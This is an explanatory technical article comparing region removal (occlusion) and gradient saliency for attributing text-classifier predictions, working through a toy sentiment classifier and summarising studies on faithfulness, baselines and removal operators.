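# Region removal and gradient saliency for text classifiers: when they agree and how to use them together

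## What the two methods ask of a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as film reviews into positive or negative, or emails into spam or not spam. Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with adjustable numbers that are set by training on labelled examples. Nobody can tell just by reading those numbers why the classifier labelled a particular review negative, so researchers have built tools to find out. Two of the oldest and simplest are region removal, often called occlusion in the literature, and gradient saliency. Region removal measures how far the classifier's score falls when a stretch of text is taken out. Gradient saliency measures how steeply the score changes with the numbers that represent each word.

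Both methods remain in use. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) ran occlusion, a gradient method and three other explainers on a network that sorts medical abstracts into five diagnostic categories. They ran several because explanation methods often pick out different words for the same prediction, which is known as the disagreement problem. Nobody has a list of the words that the network "really" used, so the explanations can't be checked against one.

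### From words to a score

A network does arithmetic, so the text has to become numbers first. Take this invented review:

> Not good. Dull script, dull ending. Ticket was cheap.

A small program called the tokeniser cuts the review into tokens, the units that the network handles. Here the tokens are nine words and four punctuation marks, though real tokenisers often split a rare word into several pieces. The network holds a table with one row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The network in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (Denil, Demiraj and colleagues, 2014) had a vocabulary of 29,493 words and used ten numbers for each word. Today's models use hundreds or thousands per token. Training adjusts the embeddings along with the rest of the network.

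Gradient saliency depends on this embedding table because it needs inputs that can change by small amounts. No word lies a thousandth of the way from "dull" to "lively", but one can change a number in the embedding of "dull" by a thousandth and measure how the classifier's output changes.

The network combines the embeddings layer by layer and finishes with one number per class, the logit. A logit can take any value, positive or negative, and the class with the highest logit wins. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

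P(c) = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

where S_c is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all classes. Either number can serve as the score, meaning the number that one sets out to explain, and the choice matters more than it seems to. Suppose that the logit for "negative" is 4 and the logit for "positive" is 0. The probability of "negative" is then 98.2%. Raise the first logit to 5 and the probability creeps up to 99.3%. The same one-point rise from 0 to 1 would have taken it from 50% to 73.1%. So a word can matter a good deal to the logit and hardly show in the probability, if the classifier was already sure.

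A class's probability also depends on the logits of the other classes, so a search procedure can raise it merely by lowering those logits. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred logits to probabilities when they generated images typical of a class. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) covers tokens, text classification and embeddings in more detail, with a chapter on each.

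### A classifier small enough to read

A real network has far too many parts for anyone to check an explanation by hand. A toy one does not. Give every word in the review a presence z between 0 and 1 that multiplies its embedding. At z = 1 the word stands as written, at z = 0 a row of zeros takes its place, and at z = 0.5 its embedding has half its normal length. Let the score, the logit for "negative", be

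S = 3·z(not)·z(good) + 2·min(1, z(dull 1) + z(dull 2)) − z(cheap)

With every word fully present this comes to 3 + 2 − 1 = 4.

The product 3·z(not)·z(good) represents the phrase "not good". It contributes three points when both words are present, and setting either presence to 0 removes all three. Neither word alone is evidence of anything in this classifier, which is roughly how negation should work.

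The two occurrences of "dull" share a term capped by min(1, …), which returns the smaller of 1 and the sum of the two presences. A single "dull" therefore earns the full two points, and the second adds nothing.

"Cheap" has a minus sign because this classifier counts a cheap ticket slightly in the film's favour. The word lowers the score for "negative" by one, so without it the score would be 5. "Script", "ending", "was" and the punctuation marks have no effect because they do not appear in the formula.

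An embedding is a point in a space of many dimensions, so it can move in directions that have nothing to do with scaling the word up or down. For the remaining word, "ticket", the score has a slope of 5 in one such direction. This slope comes from the term 5·(u · e), where e is the embedding at the position of "ticket" and u is a direction of length 1 perpendicular to the word's actual embedding. The dot product u · e measures how far e extends along u. It is zero for the word as written and stays zero for every presence between 0 and 1, because scaling the embedding down does not tilt it toward u. "Ticket" therefore adds nothing to the 4, but shifting its embedding by 0.1 along u would raise the score by 0.5. For simplicity, every embedding in the toy has length 1.

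### How much and how fast

Attributing a score means dividing the credit for it among the parts of the input. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes this as finding each input feature's contribution to the output for a chosen class, expressed as a single number. The number is positive if the feature raises the score and negative if it lowers it. For text, the features are words or longer regions.

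Region removal tests what a classifier's score would be without a given passage. The result is the score for the full text minus the score for the text without the passage. A positive result means that the passage raised the score.

The gradient measures how fast the classifier's score changes as a word's embedding changes. It is a list of slopes, one for each number in the embedding, and each slope is the change in the score per unit of change in that number. If g is the gradient and δ is a small change to the embedding, the score changes by approximately g · δ. The word stays in the text, and the approximation holds only near its original embedding.

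A large slope shows that the output is sensitive to an input, but that input may still have contributed little to the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments that grow over ten years into a capital of C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, with $100,000 put into the first and $1,000 into the second. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. Yet the first investment supplied $105,000 of the final $115,000, and the second supplied $10,000. (The paper prints $1,000 for the second contribution, which is inconsistent with its own total.) Both rankings are correct, since the slopes help someone decide what to change and the dollar amounts show where the money came from.

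The most extreme case is "ticket", which has a sensitivity of 5, the largest slope in the review, but a contribution of zero. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) make the same distinction for language models. They note that a model can be sensitive at some position in a text, but whether the word there mattered to the prediction depends on that word's actual embedding.

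Gradients can also estimate contribution. The length of a word's gradient measures sensitivity, but the dot product of the gradient and the word's embedding estimates contribution. In the toy example, this dot product is exactly the slope of the score with respect to the word's presence z, at full presence, and for "ticket" it is zero. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, derived the same dot product for a real network by taking the derivative with respect to the 1 that marks which vocabulary word is at a given position.

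Measuring the contribution of "good" also requires comparing the review with a version in which "good" is absent. The input that stands for absent text is called the baseline. In the toy, the baseline is a row of zeros for each word, and a review made up entirely of zeros scores 0, so the words together account for all four points. Bastings and Filippova mention another option, a repeated mask token, which is a placeholder that some language models learn during training. They also note that some researchers delete the word instead. A network may respond differently to zeros, a mask token and a deletion, in which case the same word gets a different contribution under each. Sensitivity at the text as written needs no baseline, because no text is removed.

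### Where the methods come from

Both methods came to text from work on images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know whether an image classifier locates the object in a photograph or relies on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The classifier's top prediction became "tennis ball" when the face was hidden and the ball was visible.

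A month later, Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient instead. They began with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the size of a weight shows how important its pixel is. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but close to any given image a linear function approximates the network, and the gradient gives that function's weights. Their map shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, and so which pixels need to change least to move the score most. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, whereas the grey square needs a new run at every position. They credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique from 2010, so the idea is older than the deep image classifiers that made it popular.

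In 2014, Denil and colleagues applied gradient maps to film reviews to pick out the sentences that would make a good summary. In a follow-up paper that December, they trained a separate, much simpler classifier on full reviews, where it reached 83.04% accuracy, and then tested it on extracts alone. It reached 82.94% on the quarter of the sentences that the gradient method ranked highest, compared with 74.87% on a random quarter. The method had evidently found the sentences that carry the sentiment. The test doesn't show whether the original network relied on those sentences, because it measured the accuracy of a different classifier.

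Six months later, *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reported a case where gradients were misleading. The researchers computed gradients for three recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text word by word. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network's gradients were large for the second clause and small for the first, yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When the researchers removed the first clause, the network confidently classified the remaining text as positive. The first clause must therefore have made the classification negative, despite its small gradients.

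Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, turned that move into a general method. Li, the first author of both papers, and his co-authors now criticized the gradient approach for its overly strong assumption that the score is a linear combination of the input features. They erased words, or single dimensions of embeddings, and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood that the network gave to the correct label. Some words had negative importance, meaning that the network did better without them. One was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", where the word's usual sense misled the network even though the sentence is praise. The word-erasure experiments used small recurrent networks, which transformers have since displaced, but the objection about linearity does not depend on the architecture.

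### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it correctly describes how the classifier arrived at its score. An explanation of the toy review that lists "cheap" as evidence for "negative" would convince many readers, since "cheap" is often an insult, but it is unfaithful because the formula has a minus sign in front of the word. An explanation that reports a steep slope for "ticket" looks like an error, but it accurately reports the classifier's sensitivity to that word.

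Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that conflating plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who already knew how the model had reasoned would not need the explanation. The same applies to comparing an explanation with words that annotators have marked as relevant, since the model may have used other words, and a faithful explanation has to show them. Plausibility is still useful, but Bastings and Filippova consider it less important for developers, who are trying to understand and perhaps repair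 a model whose reasoning need not match human intuitions.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. There is no settled way to measure that for a real classifier, so researchers rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that existing criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as "an open validation problem".

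## Finding predictive regions by removing text

Region removal needs only a classifier's output. It works the same way on a model with public weights as on one available only through a web interface, where outside users can't compute gradients. The calculation is one subtraction per region. Deciding how much text to remove at a time and what to leave in its place is harder, because both choices can change which words rank highest.

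### The procedure

The first step is to choose a class and a score. The class is normally the one the model predicted for the full text, and it stays fixed even if removing a region changes the prediction. The logit, where it is available, is a better score than the probability, because a confident model's probability hardly changes. If only probabilities are available, they can be converted into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), as Delaunay (2026) does in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*.

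Next choose the regions, which may be single words, windows of N words that slide along the text, phrases or whole sentences. Choose a removal operator too, meaning the way a region leaves the text: one can delete it, blank it out or put something else there. Run the model once on the full text and once more for each region, with only that region missing. Then rank the regions by

drop = S(full text) − S(text without the region)

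The toy review has a score of 4 for "negative". Removing its first sentence, "Not good", lowers the score by 3, and removing "Dull script, dull ending" lowers it by 2. Removing "Ticket was cheap" raises it from 4 to 5.

These three drops add up to 4, the whole score, but only because no term in the toy formula spans two sentences. Removing single words gives drops of 3 each for "not" and "good", 0 for each copy of "dull", and −1 for "cheap", which add up to 5. "Not" and "good" each get credit for the entire phrase, and "dull" gets none.

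### How much to remove at a time

The zeros for "dull" are the more serious error. They occur because either copy adds the full two points when the other is removed. Removing the three-word window "Dull script, dull" deletes both copies and lowers the score by 2. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) mention this weakness in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, noting that removal can lack sensitivity when there is more relevant text than the window covers.

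Windows overlap, so each word belongs to several of them. To get one number per word, Poerner and colleagues average the drops of all the windows that contain it:

R(t) = (1/N) · Σ_{j=1…N} [ s(X) − s(X without words t−N+j to t+j−1) ]

Here X is the text, s is the logit and t is the word's position. The window ends at word t when j = 1 and begins at word t when j = N. Ignoring punctuation, the toy review has seven three-word windows. Their drops, from left to right, are 3, 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 and −1. Fewer than N windows fit near the ends of a text, so the averages below use only those that fit.

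| Word | Drop when removed alone | Average over three-word windows |
|---|---|---|
| Not | 3 | 3.00 |
| good | 3 | 3.00 |
| Dull | 0 | 2.67 |
| script | 0 | 1.67 |
| dull | 0 | 0.67 |
| ending | 0 | 0.00 |
| Ticket | 0 | −0.33 |
| was | 0 | −0.50 |
| cheap | −1 | −1.00 |

"Dull" now gets some credit, but averaging also spreads credit between neighbouring words. The two copies of "dull" play the same role in the toy example, yet the first gets four times as much credit as the second because it is next to "Not good". "Script", which has no effect on the score, gets more credit than the second "dull". The averages are fine for colouring a text to show roughly where the evidence is, but ranking the windows themselves is a safer way to pick out predictive regions.

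The top three windows in that ranking overlap. They are "Not good. Dull", "good. Dull script" and "Dull script, dull", with drops of 3, 3 and 2. The first two drops come from the same phrase, "not good", so adding all three to get 8 counts it twice. It is better to merge the overlapping windows into one region, from "Not" to the second "dull", and run the model again without it. The score then falls by 5, from 4 to −1. Keeping only the best window in each overlapping group would lose the evidence from "Dull script, dull", because that window shares a word with "Not good. Dull".

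A three-word window is enough in the toy example because the two copies of "dull" are close together. In a longer review they might be paragraphs apart, and no window of reasonable width would reach both. A wider window also locates the important words less precisely. Poerner and colleagues tried widths of one, three and seven words, and no width was best for every network and task. It makes sense to run at least two widths and look closely at any region whose rank changes a lot between them, since redundancy and interaction both cause such changes.

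Sentences are a good starting point for anything longer than a paragraph, because there are few to try and cutting a whole one usually leaves grammatical text behind. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) adds that single tokens are ambiguous out of context, whereas a sentence expresses a complete thought. However, a large drop doesn't show which part of the sentence caused it. Phrases are a compromise between sentences and single tokens. A parser, a program that marks grammatical units, can keep "not good" together where a sliding window may cut it in half.

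Using units smaller than words seems to help little. When Delaunay ranked subwords instead of whole words, faithfulness scores changed by no more than 0.03. In long documents, even single words may be too small. Harbecke and Alt (2020) suspect in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* that removing one word there will rarely affect the prediction.

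A forty-word sentence has more chances to contain evidence than a four-word one, so the drops from removing them aren't directly comparable. Comparing each drop with the drop from removing random text of the same length corrects for this.

### What to leave in the gap

Deletion is the simplest operator. It closes the gap left by the removed words, so the model receives ordinary text with no added symbols. It needs no access to the network's internals. But the remaining words move to new positions, and the sentence may become ungrammatical or change its meaning. For example, deleting "not" from "Not good" leaves "Good". The toy classifier treats that as neutral, but a real classifier would probably classify it as positive. The drop for "not" would then include the effect of the positive meaning that the deletion created.

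Replacing a word with a zero vector keeps all the other words in their original positions. Poerner and colleagues compared this method with deletion on recurrent networks that read the beginning of a sentence and predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. The subject of the sentence should matter most for this prediction. Among sentences that the networks got right, replacing one word at a time with zeros ranked the subject first in 85% to 91% of cases, depending on the network, compared with 79% to 81% for deletion. Poerner and colleagues suspect that an empty placeholder disturbs the syntax less than a missing word does. Because of this result, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) used only zeros in their own comparison, *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*.

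Another advantage of zeros is that integrated gradients often use an all-zero baseline, so region removal and integrated gradients can measure contribution against the same baseline. But setting embeddings to zero requires access to the network's internals, and no real text contains a word whose embedding is all zeros.

A mask token also preserves the removed text's place in the input. It suits models such as BERT, whose pretraining consisted largely of predicting masked words and so included the token many times. Most large language models were instead trained to predict the next word, without mask tokens, so a mask placeholder typed into their input is just an unusual string of characters.

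*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) tested these three operators and two others: averaging the prediction over possible substitute words, and excluding the removed positions from the network's attention layers. Some operators produced inputs closer to the model's training data than others did, but changing how the model was trained helped far more than changing the operator. The choice of operator also matters for images. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) found that different patch shapes and fillings could produce contradictory explanations of the same radar image.

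### The objection that cut text is unfamiliar

Suppose a sentiment classifier labels any ungrammatical sentence negative. Harbecke and Alt imagine giving it "It's a masterpiece" and deleting the last word. The classifier switches to "negative", but it would have done so for almost any deletion that made the sentence ungrammatical. Every word in a favourable review could then get a large drop, and every word in an unfavourable review could get a drop near zero, whether or not the words carried any sentiment.

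Hase and colleagues argue that removing text causes trouble because people take an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike anything in that data, the output depends heavily on things nobody meant to explain, such as the random numbers with which training started. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because they convey different information from what people expect. The more common worry is that nobody can tell whether the score fell because information went missing or because the input looked odd. Hase and colleagues don't think this is quite the problem, since for one particular trained model the change in the text clearly caused the change in the output.

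Their example is a BERT classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in the classifier's training examples. If the classifier gives "pleasant" a probability of 0.8 for "positive" and gives the mask token 0.2, the drop is 0.6. If the same training run with a different random seed gives the mask token 0.9, the drop is −0.1, and "pleasant" appears to be evidence against "positive", even though the classifier still gives it 0.8.

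One reply is to fill the gap with believable text. Harbecke and Alt call their version OLM, for occlusion and language modelling. A language model reads the sentence with the word missing and proposes substitutes, and the drop becomes

drop(i) = f(x) − Σ_w p(w | rest of the text) · f(x with w at position i)

where f is the classifier's probability for the class and p is the language model's probability for the substitute w. In practice they drew 100 substitutes per word from BERT and averaged the results. In a review fragment that calls a film "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", only the resampling methods gave "forced" much relevance. With "warm" in its place the probability of "negative" fell to 0.0007, while with "cold" it stayed at 1.

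This example also shows a drawback of OLM. "Warm" is praise, so the drop for "forced" partly measures the effect of the compliments that BERT suggested. OLM can also understate how much the classifier relies on predictable words. If the language model puts the original word back in 90 of 100 samples, those samples contribute nothing, and the drop cannot exceed 0.10 however much the classifier relies on the word. OLM measures what a word adds beyond what its context already suggests, which is a reasonable quantity but different from what deletion measures.

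OLM and deletion give different results in practice. Across whole sentences, their scores had an average correlation of 0.60 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 on sentiment and only 0.25 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low correlation on grammar makes sense because deletion creates the errors that the classifier is looking for. The low correlations don't establish that OLM is the more faithful method. Harbecke and Alt admit that language models sometimes produce substitutes that are ungrammatical, or that are grammatical but make no sense for the task.

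The other reply is to train the model on cut text. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. The resulting models were much steadier on cut inputs and lost only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average over six datasets. This would be the stronger of the two replies if it were always possible, but it requires retraining, and the explanation then describes the retrained model rather than the original.

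 Nobody can apply it to a deployed model that they are not able to change.

### One word at a time against many combinations

Delaunay tested deletion against masking on five recent "decision models" with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The audit compares leaving out one word at a time with two methods that remove many combinations of words. LIME removes random combinations and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores, with one weight per word. KernelSHAP does much the same, but chooses its weighting so that the results estimate Shapley values. A word's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the words could be added to the text. In the toy example, the Shapley values are 1.5 each for "not" and "good", 1 for each "dull" and −1 for "cheap", which add up to 4.

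Delaunay graded each ranking by removing its top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaging the fall in the predicted answer's probability. A larger average fall means a better ranking. The table gives the smallest model's results on classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Ranking method | Fall with deletion | Fall with a mask placeholder |
|---|---|---|
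| Leaving out one word | 0.591 | 0.526 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.584 |
| Random order | 0.195 | 0.297 |

The bottom row shows that masking randomly chosen words did more harm than deleting them, so the placeholders themselves caused part of the fall. The gap between leave-one-out order and random order also shrinks from 0.396 with deletion to 0.229 with masking. Deletion looks like the better operator for models like these, which never learned a mask token. The older result in favour of zero vectors came from different networks and a different placeholder, so it doesn't contradict this.

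The combination methods also beat single-word removal, which has trouble with redundant words but not with interactions in general. In a further test, Delaunay instructed the models to treat a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". With one code word, every method ranked it first. When either of two code words was enough, as with the two copies of "dull", code words made up only 71.4% of the top two words under single-word removal, compared with 89.3% for LIME and 100% for KernelSHAP. With three interchangeable code words, the figures were 64.3%, 57.1% and 100%. When the rule required both words together, like "not good", single-word removal was right every time.

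Single-word removal did better on two other measures. On the medical notes, 55% to 56% of its top words were in the sentences that described real warning signs, compared with 48% to 52% for the combination methods. It also agreed best with the words that human annotators had highlighted. However, both measures assess plausibility rather than faithfulness. The audit is a single-author preprint, and its table of probability drops is based on 100 texts and a model that classified only 63.7% of the medical notes correctly. The code-word test is stronger evidence because it used four models and counted only cases in which the model had followed the rule.

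### Removing passages from prompts

Researchers now use the same subtraction to trace a language model's answer back to parts of its prompt. *AttriBoT*, as *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes it, takes the response that the model gave to the full prompt and approximates

drop(i) = log p(response | full prompt) − log p(response | prompt without passage i)

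If the response is a single label, this is region removal on a classifier with the log-probability as the score. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies the method to records of AI agents, which can contain many steps, and divides the score by the number of tokens in the response. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) removes one prompt word at a time and discards the sign of the change, on the grounds that a change in either direction shows dependence on the word. Discarding the sign works for finding influential words, but it would rank "cheap" among the influential words in the toy example without showing that "cheap" lowers the score.

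Redundancy also makes it hard to trace a claim to its source by removing text. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tried this on answers that models wrote with retrieved documents in the prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, removing one passage at a time scored 0.541 to 0.667 across six models. A method that fits a weighted sum to 64 random removals scored 0.507 on one of those models, no better than chance. The model can often produce the same claim from another passage or from memory, so the drop stays small whatever the source was. Removing more combinations of passages can't help when the model relies on memory, because the memorised fact is not in the prompt.

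### What it costs

A 400-word text has 398 three-word windows, so testing all of them takes 399 runs, including one for the original. If the text has twenty sentences, testing those instead takes 21 runs. Delaunay measured a median of 26 milliseconds per answer for the smallest decision model and about two seconds for the largest. At those speeds, 399 runs one after another take about ten seconds on the smallest model and thirteen minutes on the largest. A text of this length would probably take longer, since the audit used short inputs. Running several versions at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

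More careful variants need many more classifier runs. OLM's 100 substitutes per word would require up to 40,000 runs for the same text, not counting the language model. Testing every pair of non-overlapping three-word windows, to catch evidence that occurs twice, would take 78,210. KernelSHAP avoids this by sampling combinations, which the audit capped at 512 per text.

Rezaee and colleagues do the heavy computation in advance by training a separate network on a language model's prompts and responses. The network then estimates which prompt sentences mattered without running the language model again. Its estimates are based on patterns it learned in training, so they don't directly measure the drop caused by removing a sentence.

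In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the same drop with fewer runs. They let each token fade gradually from present to absent and write the score as a Taylor series, whose terms describe the score's slope, curvature and so on at the full text. If the higher terms shrink fast enough, the number of runs needed depends on the acceptable error and not on the length of the prompt. They tested the method on a small retrieval task with a one-billion-parameter model, so its value for long documents and large models is still uncertain. The first term of the series is the ordinary gradient, which a single backward pass computes for every token at once.

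## Computing gradient saliency for the same prediction

A backward pass starts at the score and works back through the network's layers to the embeddings. At each layer it multiplies by that layer's slopes, following the chain rule, and it ends with one slope for every number in every embedding. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward run. Computing the gradient for a 400-word text therefore takes about as much computation as three runs of the classifier, compared with 399 runs for removing every three-word window. Bastings and Filippova point out that the gradient takes one line of code in a standard framework.

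### The procedure

The gradient should use the same class and score as the removal run. If the drops are in logits, it has to be the gradient of that logit. With two classes, the slope of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the difference between the two logits. The toy review gets a probability of 98.2% when the logit for "positive" is 0, so each slope of the probability is less than 2% of the matching slope of the logit difference. The ranking of words within the review stays the same, but words in confidently classified reviews would look unimportant next to words in uncertain ones.

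A large language model used as a classifier writes its label as text, so the score has to come from the probabilities of the label's tokens. *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models by their attributions, sums the log-probabilities of an answer option's tokens and takes the gradient of that sum. However, the gradient of a label's log-probability shrinks as the model becomes certain of that label. With two single-token labels, the difference between their log-probabilities avoids this problem because it equals the difference between their logits.

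The next step is to run the model forward on the full text and backward from the score to the embeddings. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, should be off, or the gradient will change from run to run. Many transformers add a position vector to each word's embedding before the first layer. The gradient is the same for the word's embedding and for the sum, because adding a constant doesn't change a slope. But a dot product with the gradient depends on which of the two vectors one uses, so the choice is worth recording.

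The remaining steps are to reduce each token's gradient vector to one number, join the pieces of split words, and combine the scores of neighbouring words so that they can be compared with removed regions.

### Reducing a vector to one number

Let e be a word's embedding and g its gradient. The gradient length is the ordinary length of the vector:

gradient length = ‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + … )

Gradient × input is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

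gradient × input = g · e

Integrated gradients also needs a baseline. Write x for all the embeddings of the text together, b for the same number of baseline vectors, and b_i for the baseline at word i. The method moves the whole text in a straight line from b to x and averages the gradient along the way:

IG(i) = (e_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ g_i(b + α(x − b)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual text, and g_i(…) is word i's gradient at that point on the line.

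In the toy review, every gradient except that of "ticket" either is zero or lies along the word's own embedding, which has length 1. With zeros as the baseline, the methods give these scores:

| Word | Gradient length | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| good | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Dull | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| script | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ending | 0 | 0 | 0 |
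| Ticket | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| was | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cheap | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The gradient length is never negative, so "cheap" gets a value of 1 even though it counts against the prediction. Ancona and colleagues left absolute gradients out of their comparison for this reason. The length is best read as an upper limit, because a small change of size d in a word's embedding can move the score by at most about d times the gradient length. Reaching that limit may require moving the embedding in a direction where no real word lies, as with "ticket".

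One can keep the sign by adding up the slopes, as Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues did in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model* (2018). That sum is the slope of the score when every number in the embedding rises by the same amount, a change unrelated to adding or removing the word. Signed gradients performed poorly in their test, which ranked the dimensions of a document's representation inside a convolutional classifier and set the top 150 to zero. On positive Yelp reviews, accuracy stayed at 96.4% with the gradient ranking, higher than the 92.7% with random dimensions. It fell to 2.1% with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the score and divides it among the inputs one layer at a time. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common form of LRP equals gradient × input in networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.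 The missing multiplication by the input may therefore explain much of the gap.

**Gradient × input.** The dot product of a word's gradient and embedding equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine restores the sign for "cheap" and gives "ticket" a score of zero, because its gradient is at right angles to its embedding. But a word with a longer embedding gets a larger score for the same slope. The method also implicitly uses an all-zero embedding as its baseline, since it estimates how far the classifier's score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero and the slope stayed constant.

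The scores in the table add up to 5, although the classifier's score is 4. If every word's presence shrinks by 1%, the "not good" term falls by about 2% because both of its factors shrink, so gradient × input counts its three points twice. The "dull" term doesn't change, so its two points aren't counted. The "cheap" term is counted once, which makes the total 6 + 0 − 1 = 5. In a linear score with no constant term, every term is counted once, which fits the observation in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that gradient × input scores add up correctly when the model is linear.

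Integrated gradients averages each word's slope along a path on which every word has the same presence α, rising from 0 to 1. The slope for "not" is 3α, which averages to 1.5, and the slope for "good" is the same. Each "dull" has a slope of 2 until α reaches 0.5, when the two presences add up to 1, and a slope of 0 after that, so its average is 1. "Cheap" has a slope of −1 throughout.

These scores add up to 4, which illustrates the property known as completeness:

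Σ_i IG(i) = S(x) − S(b)

Completeness holds because, at each small step along the path, the change in the score equals the sum of each word's slope times its movement. Adding these changes from start to finish gives the total difference in the score. Completeness fixes only this total, so giving all four points to "script" would also satisfy it.

In practice, the integral becomes an average over m points on the path. With one point, at the actual text, and a baseline of zeros, the result is gradient × input. With evenly spaced points at the end of each step, the toy scores add up to 4.2 for five steps and 4.04 for 25. Using the middle of each step gives exactly 4 with only two steps, though a real network won't generally give an exact total with so few. Comparing the total with S(x) − S(b) shows whether there are enough steps and takes little extra compute. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only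 LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) uses 16 steps on models with seven and eight billion parameters to balance stability and memory. By the rule of thumb above, that takes as much compute as 48 forward runs.

More steps can't correct an unsuitable baseline. Suppose the baseline vector for "ticket" is a mask token's embedding that extends 0.2 along the direction u, while the other words keep zero baselines. "Ticket" then scores 5 × (0 − 0.2) = −1 instead of 0, even though the classifier and the review are unchanged. The word scores still add up to the difference between the review's score and the baseline's, which is now 3 because the baseline review scores 1.

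*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a mask token is a good baseline for a diffusion language model, because the model is trained to fill in masked tokens at every position and so learns to treat a mask as missing information. Models trained to predict the next token have no such baseline, since padding tokens are as unfamiliar to them as zeros. For those models, it makes sense to try at least two baselines and to be cautious about any word's score that depends heavily on the choice.

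### Word pieces and regions

When the tokeniser splits a word, the right score for the word under gradient × input or integrated gradients is the sum of its pieces' scores, because each is an estimated contribution and adding them leaves the total unchanged. Gradient lengths are not contributions, so a reasonable substitute for summing them is to join the pieces' gradients into one long vector and take its length, though words with many pieces still tend to score higher.

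Regions offer the same choice on a larger scale. These are the results for the toy review's sentences:

| Sentence | G × I, sum | G × I, average | G × I, maximum | IG, sum | IG, average | IG, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not good. | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Dull script, dull ending. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ticket was cheap. | −1 | −0.33 | 0 | −1 | −0.33 | 0 |

The sum suits comparison with region removal because both measure the region as a whole. For integrated gradients, the sums are 3, 2 and −1, the same as the drops from removing each sentence. But the sum favours long sentences, as removal does, and strong evidence for and against the prediction can cancel within a region, making the region look neutral.

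Averaging corrects for length, but in a forty-word sentence a single decisive word adds only a fortieth of its score to the average. For windows of equal width, the sum and the average give the same ranking. The maximum finds the decisive word at any length, but it ignores everything else in the region, including all negative evidence, and a single extreme value can distort it. With gradient lengths, the maximum ranks "Ticket was cheap" first with a score of 5, because of a word that contributes nothing. The average ranks "Not good" first, by 3 to 2.

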